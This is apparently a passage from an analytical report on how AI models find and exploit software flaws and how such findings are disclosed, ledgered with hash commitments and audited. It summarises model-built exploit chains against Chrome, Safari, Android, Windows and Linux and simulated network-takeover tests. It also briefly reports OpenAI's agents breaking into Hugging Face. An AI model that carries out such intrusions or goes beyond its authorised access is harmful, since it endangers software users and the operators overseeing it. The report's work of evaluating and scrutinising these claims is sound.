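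Attempts to exploit a flaw can begin before it is made public. According to Hacktron, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaw on 17 October, four days before PHP released the fix and the public learned of the flaw, so someone evidently had the details already. Widespread attempts began only after disclosure, but the fix came out the same day, so it isn't possible to say which helped attackers more. Successful attacks were much rarer than attempts, partly because attackers had to adapt the exploit to each target. That obstacle may not last, because Hacktron reports that leading models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours, though the open models it tested failed.

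Supporters of publication answer that the patch reveals the flaw anyway, because an attacker can study what changed. Specialists used to need a long time to turn a patch into an attack. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, which Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Turning a patch into an exploit now takes far less effort. Working only from the patches and the two versions of the software, Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Its eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing, or about $2,000 each, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. By comparison, Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices. Firefox users were exposed for longer, because the repaired code was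 public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released the version that contained it.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and counted the fastest of three attempts, so typical times would be longer. A real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection. But others have reached similar results with weaker models. A Hacktron researcher used Claude Opus to build an exploit for the outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord, using known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that the work took a week, $2,283 in computing and about 20 hours of human help. In another Anthropic test, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*, Mythos Preview picked 40 promising candidates from 100 known Linux flaws and exploited more than half of those 40.

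So a developer that keeps the steps secret after a patch can't expect to hold off a well-equipped attacker for long, but it can still hold off others. Even Mythos Preview failed to exploit ten of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows ones. Publishing working exploits for the flaws it failed to exploit would have given attackers more than the patch alone did, including attackers who could not have built an exploit themselves.

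For memory errors, there is good reason to treat the crash input and the working exploit differently. Mythos Preview produced 13 of its 14 Firefox crashes within 40 minutes, so publishing a crash input after the patch would save a capable attacker little time. Turning a crash into an exploit was much harder for every model in the test. This distinction doesn't hold for simple logic errors. An outsider could start the attack on Artifactory with a single forged request, so publishing a precise test for the flaw would reveal most of the attack.

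### The October 2026 report on five attacks

On 27 October 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*. An unreleased research model, it announced, had found flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux and built a working attack on each. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) summarises the five:

- In Chrome, the model joined four flaws so that a web page could break through the browser's layers of protection and run code outside them.
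- In Safari, a malicious page could read cookies and browsing history and make requests to other sites where the user had logged in.
- On Android, someone holding a stolen, locked phone could extract photos over a USB cable.
- A few network packets could crash a Windows server, and repeating them kept it down. The attack did not steal data or run code.
- On Linux, an outsider without an account could run commands with full control of a server.

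Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that the Chrome attack opened the Calculator app on a Mac with a standard Chrome installation once the page had loaded, without another click. Opening Calculator is a common, harmless way to prove that an attacker could have run any program.

Anthropic also said that Google had assigned 62 CVEs to its Chrome findings and fixed them by version 156. Anthropic counted 13 flaws that escape the browser's sandbox and 21 that could take over the part of Chrome that displays pages. The demonstration used only four flaws, so the public evidence for at least 58 of the 62 is Google's decision to number and fix them. Google's bulletin supports part of the total by crediting several flaws to Anthropic researchers "assisted by Claude", according to IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali*.

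Outsiders had more trouble matching two of the other attacks to public records. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic said that Google had dealt with the Android problem, but The Hacker News could not find the fix. Without an identified fix, outsiders cannot run the same test on a repaired phone. For the Windows flaw, CVE-2026-33096, Anthropic described an error in the handling of QUIC, a network protocol, while the public record lists the error in the web component HTTP.sys. Both may be right, because the newest version of HTTP, the web's protocol, runs over QUIC. Reproduction steps that included the name of the faulty file would show where the error is.

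Anthropic withheld more than it had to. The Italian technology site TuttoTech pointed out in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company had not named the model or described every stage of the work, so readers cannot tell how much people contributed. The model built the Chrome attack after some initial guidance. Describing that guidance would have helped readers judge the model without giving attackers much they could use once the flaws were fixed.

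Anthropic had better reason to withhold the Linux exploit. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432* reports that the kernel developers committed a fix on 5 October and published the CVE ten days later, and that vendors heard of the exploit privately. But most Linux users get their kernel from a distributor such as Red Hat or Ubuntu, and must wait for that distributor to adopt the fix. When Anthropic's report appeared, 22 days after the fix, Debian, SUSE, Oracle and Amazon had prepared updates, while Red Hat and Ubuntu had not. Red Hat fixed its main versions on 1 November. Ubuntu was still testing its fixes in November, according to The Hacker News' *Red Hat Patches 9.8-Rated Linux TCP RCE Flaw* (2026).

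Mynavi News writes that Anthropic waited its usual 45 days after a patch. The Linux dates don't fit this account, unless the wait covers only the exploit's code.

The details Anthropic released about the Linux attack were useful to defenders. Severity scores for the flaw ranged from 5.9 at Red Hat to 9.8 from the kernel developers and Ubuntu, according to CNews' *В ядре Linux найдена крайне опасная «дыра» 10-летней давности* (2026). Red Hat had scored it low because the attacker needs precise timing. Anthropic largely addressed that objection with its test, without publishing any code. A failed attempt results only in a failed connection, so the attacker can keep trying, and full control took 53 minutes in all. Red Hat's later advisory classed the flaw as critical, though it isn't clear whether Anthropic's test was the reason.

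The demonstration could also mislead people about who was exposed. Anthropic attacked a server that accepted multipath TCP, an extension that lets one connection use several network routes. According to IT-Administrator, Red Hat clarified that the flaw exists even without the extension. *Remote code execution on Linux systems with multipath TCP*, a short article on LWN, explains that many administrators had the extension switched on without knowing, because programs in the Go language use it by default. A report that describes one tested environment should also state which other environments the finder believes are affected.

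Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated any of the five attacks. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, noted that the report documents no independent repetition and that the model isn't publicly available. The flaws themselves are well supported, at least where a public fix exists. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the kernel developers fixed flaws that Anthropic reported, and Akamai published its own analysis of the Linux error. But the evidence that the attacks worked as described, and that the model built them with little help, still comes from Anthropic.

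### Releasing the steps in stages

The usual answer to this conflict is to release the steps in stages, starting with the maintainer, who should receive everything at once, including any working exploit. Mozilla writes in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* that Anthropic's first reports included reproducible tests, so its engineers could validate the bugs themselves and fix them before Firefox 148 came out.

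The next copy goes in confidence to a checker, who needs the same steps, the proof-of-concept file and, once a fix exists, both the vulnerable and fixed versions of the software. The checker can then publish how many findings worked, how many attempts they took and what level of proof each reached, without revealing where the flaws are. For the October report, a checker could have run the Linux exploit while Ubuntu's users were still waiting for their update.

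The developer publishes the steps last, after the fix has reached most users. For a memory error, it could start with the affected versions, an input that triggers the fault and the result on the fixed version, and hold back the exploit for longer or permanently. This would help administrators as well as sceptics. Mynavi News' *Linuxカーネルに重大な脆弱性、遠隔攻撃の恐れ* (2026) points out that administrators can't judge whether a machine is safe from the version number alone, because Linux distributors often add a fix to an older kernel. A test input can show that a machine is still vulnerable, although with a timing flaw like this one a negative result would prove little. When the steps amount to the attack, as with Artifactory, the developer can't publish a partial version first and has to wait longer.

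A fixed delay is a crude way to set the publication date. Forty-five days from the kernel fix would end on 19 November, long after Debian's users could install the fix but perhaps only shortly after Ubuntu's could. A better rule would count the delay from when the main distributors have released their updates. It would also need a final deadline, because Xiao and colleagues note that medical devices and industrial control systems often can't install updates promptly, and some may never do so.

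## Reporting on flaws that must stay secret for now

A developer that promises a report by a fixed date will usually have to write about flaws it can't yet name. When Project Glasswing began, Anthropic's policy gave maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw, and Anthropic generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Those periods add up to the 135-day limit given in The AI Track's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Preview With Technical Security Findings From Project Glasswing*. A flaw reported on launch day and patched on the last permitted day could therefore stay secret until 20 August, 45 days after the public report was due on 6 July.

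On 6 July, the report could have described at most about 275 flaws in detail, or roughly one in six of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Only flaws patched by 22 May would have completed the 45-day wait, and Anthropic knew of 97 patched flaws around that date. By Garrity's count, another 178 had passed the 90-day deadline by early June or would reach it by 9 July. For flaws outside that 275, the report could give their number, their severity and how long maintainers had known about them, along with fingerprints that let readers check the details once they became public.

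### Shorter windows from 2027

In November 2026 two prominent finders shortened their disclosure windows. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, announced its change on 13 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Anthropic followed three days later, the magazine reported.

| Policy | Details if no patch appears | Details if a patch appears in time |
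|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, flaws reported before 1 January 2027 | 90 days after the report | 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, flaws reported from 1 January 2027 | 30 days after the report for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero, before the change | 90 days after the report | 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero, after the change | 90 days after the report, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | The same date, patch or no patch |

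Google Project Zero's change affects slow vendors most. *90+30 policy* explains that under the old rule, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. Under the new rule, Project Zero publishes on day 90 in both cases. Users of the product patched on day 83 therefore have 23 fewer days to install the fix before publication, while users of the product patched on day 47 have 13 more. Once the limit falls to 30 days, a vendor will have to patch within a week or two to leave its users much time.

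Anthropic will still give users time to install a patch. The longest ordinary wait before disclosing a serious flaw will fall from 135 days to 60, so a report published 90 days after a programme began could describe every serious flaw reported in the first 30 days. Exceptions will reduce that number somewhat, because Anthropic may give a maintainer 14 more days if a fix is under way and may wait longer after a patch that is hard to install.

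Garrity noticed in June that Anthropic's policy seemed to contradict itself. In one passage, Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or when a patch was released, whichever came first. In another, it promised to wait 45 days after the patch. The new policy repeats both passages with shorter periods. Presumably Anthropic means to publish basic facts when the patch appears and full technical details later, but it doesn't define the difference between the two, so outsiders can't always tell whether an entry is late.

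The new deadlines also don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. A report that counts such findings needs to say how many have no deadline, because those without one could remain unnamed indefinitely. All of a developer's findings can lack a deadline in the same way. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the company's timelines open-ended by default, to give maintainers time for complex fixes.

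### Why finders want less time, and what it costs maintainers

The main argument for shorter windows is that flaws no longer stay secret for long. Anthropic wrote in its 16 November post, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that it was seeing more such rediscoveries. If so, a long window leaves users unaware of flaws that attackers may already know.

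Some independent evidence supports this. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate vulnerability reports as in 2023, though that increase may partly reflect a rise in reports of all kinds, for which Google gives no figure. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* says that researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, and learned that ten people had already reported it within six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but third parties who had found the same class of flaw published it within hours.

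Leaks are a separate problem, though they have the same effect on users. The research firm Calif published a flaw in Java early, on 17 November, because word of it had got out, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). In October, details leaked of a PHP flaw that Calif had found. Neither leak shows that another model would have found the flaw. A contributor to an Openwall security mailing list went further than Anthropic and was tempted to assume that others can trivially find any flaw discovered with a language model, which would make embargoes on such flaws pointless. That assumption is too sweeping, because even the same model can find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next.

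Project Zero has two more reasons, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit almost at once, so waiting a month after the patch to publish details may give users a false sense of safety. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It no longer has time to argue with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed, and a disclosure date that doesn't depend on the patch makes that unnecessary.

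Project Zero ignores severity for a similar reason. It holds that a flaw's severity affects how much harm an attack would do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic's two-speed system gives serious flaws priority, which makes sense for maintainers who can't fix everything at once. But Anthropic also says it will generally defer to the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer who downgrades a flaw from high to medium could gain 15 days.

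Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly cutting its deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared having to put Project Zero's bugs ahead of more dangerous ones from elsewhere, and warned that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually burn out and give up. Project Zero responded to the vendors by phasing in the cuts over more than a year, while Anthropic gave about six weeks' notice.

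Project Zero's record suggests that deadlines can work, at least for the vendors it deals with. Google Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 flaws over about four and a half years. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, leaving only 60 (3%) without a patch at publication. Maintainers had patched a much smaller share of Anthropic's early reports, at most 39% after more than five months, though many of these maintainers are volunteers and some reports needed no patch. If maintainers keep to this pace in 2027, Anthropic will either publish many serious flaws before a fix exists or grant many exceptions.

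Anthropic plans to help maintainers by sending a proposed patch where it can and by agreeing on a sustainable pace with projects that face many reports. It will also aim to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, down from 30. These measures help maintainers who lack information more than those who lack time, because somebody still has to test the patch, and curl's maintainers found that most of the patches they received needed more work.

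### Announcing a report without its details

A finder can also announce that a report exists long before publishing its contents. Project Zero began a trial of this in July 2025 (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, joined the trial. The entries appear in public tables such as Google Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025*. Once the vendor fixes the flaw or decides not to, the entry moves to a second table, which has columns for the date of the fix and the number of days it took.

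An entry that names the vendor and gives a deadline is better evidence for a sceptic than a total, because the vendor can contradict it and anybody can see when the deadline has passed. Anthropic's ledger omits the project's name until the disclosure window closes, so an outsider who doubts an entry doesn't know which project to ask.

But a name also helps attackers, especially when the product is small. Knowing that Windows contains a serious flaw barely helps them, because Windows is so large. If the product is a library with a few thousand lines of code, an attacker can point a model at all of it the same afternoon. Schneier had a mixed reaction to the trial in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025). A reasonable compromise would be to name large products at once but give only a total for small projects until they have a fix.

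### How a hash commitment works

Hash commitments let a developer commit to a finding without even naming the project. Echo, the invented program from the section on reproduction steps, has a flaw that reveals other people's data when a user overstates the length of a word. Suppose the finder wants to record the discovery on 1 March, while everyone still runs the faulty version.

First, the finder writes the finding down in a fixed format:

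```
{"id":"DEMO-1","poc_sha256":null,"project":"echo","steps":"Run version 1.2. Send the word cat with length 13. The reply is catBLUE HERON.","title":"Reply reveals memory"}
```

The format has to be exact because one extra space would change the fingerprint. Anthropic sorts the fields by name, leaves no spaces between them and uses the standard text encoding UTF-8. Its real documents have more fields, such as severity ratings.

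The finder then runs the document through SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. On 1 March the finder publishes only this fingerprint and the date. When Echo's users have had time to install the fix, the finder publishes the document. Anyone can then run the same formula on it and compare the result with the fingerprint from March.

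If the finder had secretly changed the length from 13 to 14, the new fingerprint would look completely different. To cheat, the finder would have to prepare two documents with the same fingerprint and later reveal whichever suited. No known method is much better than producing documents until two match, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a 78-digit number far beyond what any computer could manage.

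An attacker also cannot work backwards from the fingerprint to the document. The only known approach is to guess the whole document and check whether its fingerprint matches. This could succeed with a record as short as the one for Echo, because an attacker who knew the standard wording could try the names of ten thousand programs and find the right one in a moment.

The usual protection is to add a long random number to the document before computing the fingerprint. Anthropic's list of fields doesn't include one. Its documents are still very hard to guess, because they can contain long technical descriptions, times and finding numbers, and someone guessing would have to get every character right. Adding a random number would take almost no effort and would remove the small remaining danger.

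An entry in Anthropic's ledger starts with only the fingerprint and a commitment date. After reporting the flaw, Anthropic adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project, the type of flaw and normally the full document. If a security firm has since changed its severity rating, the page shows both the new rating and the sealed one, so readers can see whether the flaw was rated "critical" only after the document was sealed.

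### What a fingerprint cannot prove

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the document, but not that the document is true. The finder of the Echo flaw could have sealed the same steps without ever running them, and the fingerprint would still match. Only a person who follows the steps, or a maintainer who confirms the flaw, can show that the finding is real.

The document may also lack the parts a sceptic most wants. In the Echo record, the field for the proof-of-concept file's fingerprint contains "null", meaning that the finder didn't supply one. Anthropic also enters "null" in any field whose value it doesn't know or chooses not to commit. Readers discover the gap only when Anthropic reveals the document. Anthropic could tell them in advance how many of the sealed documents contain reproduction steps, which wouldn't help attackers.

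The dates are a more serious weakness. According to Anthropic's dashboard, the "Date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint or first listed it. Suppose another researcher publishes a flaw on 1 September, and on 5 September Anthropic adds an entry for it with a commitment date of 20 August. The entry would prove only that the document existed by 5 September, even though its date would suggest that Anthropic found the flaw first. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, but a sceptic can't rule it out from the ledger alone.

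An outside timestamp would solve the problem. A timestamping service signs a fingerprint together with the current time, and a public web archive can keep a dated copy of the page. One fingerprint of the whole ledger would cover every entry, so Anthropic wouldn't need thousands of timestamps. It already publishes a checksum with each version of the dashboard. If that checksum covers the whole ledger, Anthropic would only have to submit it to a timestamping service or web archive on the same day.

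Finally, a developer could publish fingerprints for many guesses and reveal only the good ones. If it published fingerprints for 10,000 guesses and revealed the 100 that maintainers had confirmed, all 100 would match and the model would appear to make no mistakes. Permanent entries prevent this because the other 9,900 fingerprints would stay public. Anthropic says it never removes a fingerprint and instead marks entries as withdrawn or duplicate.

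This protection is weaker for findings withdrawn before their details become public. Those entries keep only the fingerprint, the commitment date and a withdrawal mark, so a reader can't tell a false alarm from an edit. Anthropic could give a reason for each withdrawal, and could publish the document when the finding was false, since there would be no flaw to keep secret.

Outsiders can't use the ledger to check Anthropic's largest totals either, because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. It has no fingerprints for the other 30,000 or so candidates.

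### How Anthropic has kept its ledger

Anthropic originally said that it published a fingerprint "immediately" once an outside firm had validated a finding, according to a copy of the text in ThreatCluster's *Disclosure ledger*. But Garrity wrote in September that Anthropic's ledger, launched on 22 May, had not been updated until the previous week. A finding validated in early June would have had no public fingerprint for nearly three months. Protection against backdating depends on prompt publication, so the ledger provided almost none during those months.

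The delay also affected deadlines. On 9 June, Garrity found ten undisclosed entries that had already passed 90 days and 168 more that would pass it within the next 30 days, a period he called the real test of Anthropic's policy. Some of these delays were probably legitimate, because Anthropic could grant extensions and also waited 45 days after a patch. But even a flaw patched on 9 July, the last day of that period, would normally have been due for publication by 23 August, three days before the next update. Anthropic therefore missed the deadline for any of the 168 that had no extension, and the ledger doesn't show which ones had one.

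Garrity also found that the "public reveal" dates in the ledger didn't match the days the details appeared. This would make late disclosures look on time to anyone who hadn't saved an earlier copy. Bulk updates are a likely explanation, since Anthropic may have entered the date each flaw was due for disclosure. Adding a column for the actual publication date would fix this.

Anthropic has updated the ledger more often since then, with new versions listed in its notes for 2 October and 2 November. In the November notes, Anthropic also disclosed several corrections. It now gives dates in universal time instead of Pacific Time, which moves some of them by a day. More importantly, it relabelled the "Reported to tracker" date as "Discovered or logged", and this date can now be earlier than before. Anyone using the ledger to decide who found a flaw first needs to know which version a date comes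 from.

When Anthropic publishes a wrong CVE or GHSA number, it crosses the number out but leaves it visible. It keeps a wrong patch date on the finding's timeline as a correction. These are good rules because they let readers see what Anthropic got wrong, which they couldn't do if it quietly replaced the old data.

Missed deadlines remain the largest problem. On 16 November Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days for high and critical flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit. The extension could cover hundreds of flaws, given how few of the early reports had led to a patch by November.

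The extension is easy to defend, because publishing a serious flaw with no fix puts users at risk. Anthropic says it will put the reports that are still unfixed on its dashboard from 1 January 2027, according to IT之家's *AI 找漏洞太快*. It could keep that promise by publishing the project's name, the severity and the date of the report, while withholding the reproduction steps until a fix or a workaround exists. This would show users that they have a problem and show sceptics that the deadline was real.

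## Who checks the report

While a flaw is secret, outsiders can get its reproduction steps only from the developer or the maintainer, so the best-informed checkers tend to have ties to one of them. People without such ties usually have to work from public records.

| Checker | What it sees | What it judges best | Its interests | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage firms | Candidates that Anthropic sends them | Whether a flaw is real and how severe | Anthropic engages them | Verdicts appear on Anthropic's dashboard |
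| Maintainers | Reports about their own software | Whether the flaw matters in practice | Saving time, and sometimes their product's reputation | Anything about their own software |
| Partner companies | The model's findings in their own code | Whether the model helped them | Some invest in Anthropic or sell security products | Their own results, usually without the code |
| Outside analysts | Public records | Whether the totals add up | Some sell vulnerability data or rival tools | Everything they find |
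| Government institutes | The model itself | What the model can do in a set test | They need developers to give them access | Test results |
| Coordinators such as CERT/CC | Cases that someone brings to them | Who needs to fix a flaw, and when | Getting flaws fixed | Advisories on single flaws |
| Paid auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Whether a total is right, given the right specialists | The developer usually chooses and pays them | Whatever the contract allows |

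### How much the interests matter

A triage firm that hopes for more work from Anthropic has some reason to judge Claude's findings generously. The firms seem to have resisted this, at least on severity, since Anthropic's dashboard shows that they downgraded many findings Claude had rated critical. The greater weakness is that Anthropic chooses which candidates the firms see, and even an impartial firm can't correct for that.

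Maintainers know the software best, and most have no stake in Anthropic's sales. But a company may want to play down a flaw in its product, and a tired volunteer may dismiss a report too quickly. Each maintainer also sees only a tiny share of the findings.

The partners' interests are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates. If Ottenheimer is right that Google, Nvidia and Cisco are investors, they could not serve as evaluators under that standard. His June brief adds that partners share up to $100 million in model credits and sell products that benefit from alarm about AI attacks. But Cisco published the comparison that Ottenheimer cites against Mythos, so an investor doesn't always say what would raise the share price. Data from a partner, such as Mozilla's breakdown of its Firefox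 bugs, deserves more weight than a partner's praise.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and gains customers when people worry about flaws or about who is counting them. AISLE sells a competing scanner. These interests are less of a problem when the evidence is public, because a reader who doubts one of Garrity's percentages can recalculate it from the ledger.

However, outsiders can check only so much with public data. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that high and critical CVEs at the 21 organisations it studied were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from companies spending more on the search. It also sought more details about XBOW's test of web attacks, which Anthropic had quoted, but could not confirm any with the company.

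A coordinator such as CERT/CC knows how to handle secret flaws and has no obvious reason to flatter an AI developer. But it would see an unusual selection of reports, because under Anthropic's policy an outside coordinator comes in mainly when a maintainer doesn't reply. Its job is also to get each flaw fixed, which doesn't require estimating how often the model is right.

### What the British government tested

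The best-known government tests of Mythos Preview, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how well the model attacks computers in simulations. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, averaged over five runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

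AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would score three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version had improved.

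These results support Anthropic's claim that the model can carry out attacks with little help, and they are credible because AISI designed the tests and ran competing models on them. They don't verify a count of flaws in real software. AISI built weaknesses into the networks, so a success shows that the model could find and exploit them. The scores don't measure how often the model would report a flaw in sound code, and AISI didn't check Anthropic's candidate flaws. The networks also had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

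AISI acknowledged these limits and said it would track AI-driven vulnerability discovery on real systems. The field has long faced this general problem. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make such results apply much beyond the test settings.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), an embedded evaluator would have access comparable to an employee's, watch models in training and talk to staff. Such an evaluator could check a vulnerability count properly because they could see the candidates that never reach the public ledger.

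Anthropic's first choice, announced on 18 September, was the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture doesn't meet the standard that a group of evaluators had proposed in an open letter, which was that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

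The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, looks stronger. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR may object to them in public. Evaluators with the lowest level of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

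METR also depends on developers. Its *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. It has still published critical reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the reviewers did not think Anthropic's February 2026 risk report adequately supported its conclusion. They objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey, among other things.

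OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It promised the four firms "deep access" to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short pilots, and the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

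Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Staff may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

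The pledges have given some reviewers enough access to check a count of software flaws, but none of the assignments announced so far covers one. OpenAI's four assessors will study whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards would catch them if they didn't. SecureBio is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The list of reviews that METR had published by 5 November contains nothing on vulnerability totals.

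### Rules worth borrowing

Anthropic wrote in September that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Existing drafts could be adapted, though none was written for vulnerability counts.

STREAM, a standard from 2025, covers how developers report tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities. It asks for details of how the developer built and scored the test, which version of the model was tested, how the testers tried to get the best performance out of it, how people did on comparable tasks, and how the developer interpreted the result. Most of this applies easily to vulnerability reports, which can name the exact model, the scaffold and the budget, define a valid finding, and give the number of runs with a margin of error. The scoring applies less well, because a test has an answer key, while nobody knows how many flaws a real program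 contains. A report can therefore estimate how many of the model's findings are right, but not what share of the program's flaws the model found.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies, helped develop a January 2026 proposal for four "AI Assurance Levels". These range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor could check a sample of candidates at one of the lower levels, but would need a level closer to the top to prove that the developer hadn't deleted thousands of bad candidates beforehand.

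The most useful rules for publication come from METR and Apollo. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that reports disclose redactions and limits on access. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets the company ask for confidential material to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, and will list the questions it couldn't assess. An auditor of undisclosed vulnerabilities needs these rights because some material will always have to be removed from its reports.

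OpenAI's terms bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would be a poor one to copy. Under it, an auditor could not have told the public whether the attacks in Anthropic's October report worked, because an unreleased model had built them.

### Auditing the unchecked candidates

As of 2 November, outside firms had not reviewed 31,590 of Anthropic's candidate vulnerabilities. An auditor could estimate how many of these are valid by checking about 380 randomly chosen ones.

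The calculation starts with the margin of error, here five percentage points at 95% confidence. The number 1.96 comes from the bell curve, where 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Nobody knows the valid share in advance, so the auditor assumes 50%, which requires the largest sample:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

A small correction applies because the list is finite:

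384 ÷ (1 + 383 ÷ 31,590) ≈ 380

The length of the list hardly affects the number of checks needed. A list of 5,000 would still need about 357. Greater precision costs more, because a margin of two points would take about 2,230 checks. At the firms' average rate of 27 a day, 380 checks would take two weeks.

Anthropic would first have to freeze the list, number the candidates and publish a fingerprint of the file, so that it could not replace weak candidates after the sample was drawn. The auditor would then draw the sample using a random number that neither side controls, such as the result of a later public lottery. The auditor should also compare the list with the logs of the model's runs to check whether any candidates were removed before the freeze.

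For each sampled candidate, the auditor needs full reproduction steps and the proof-of-concept file, if there is one. The auditor should not see the model's severity rating until they have chosen their own. Some candidates will be only suspicions, with no working input. The auditor must keep these in the sample and try to determine from the code whether they are real vulnerabilities, because replacing them with easier cases would make the model look better than it is.

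People have to make the final judgement. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside investigators spent six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If an audit relied on a model in this way, it would again produce model-graded totals, which it was meant to replace.

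Suppose the auditor finds 304 of the 380 valid. That is 80%, with a margin of error of about four points, which is smaller than it would be for a share near 50%. The whole list would then contain between about 24,000 and 26,500 valid candidates. If the auditor couldn't decide on 20 of the rest, the report should say so and give the share as 80% to 85% before the margin of error.

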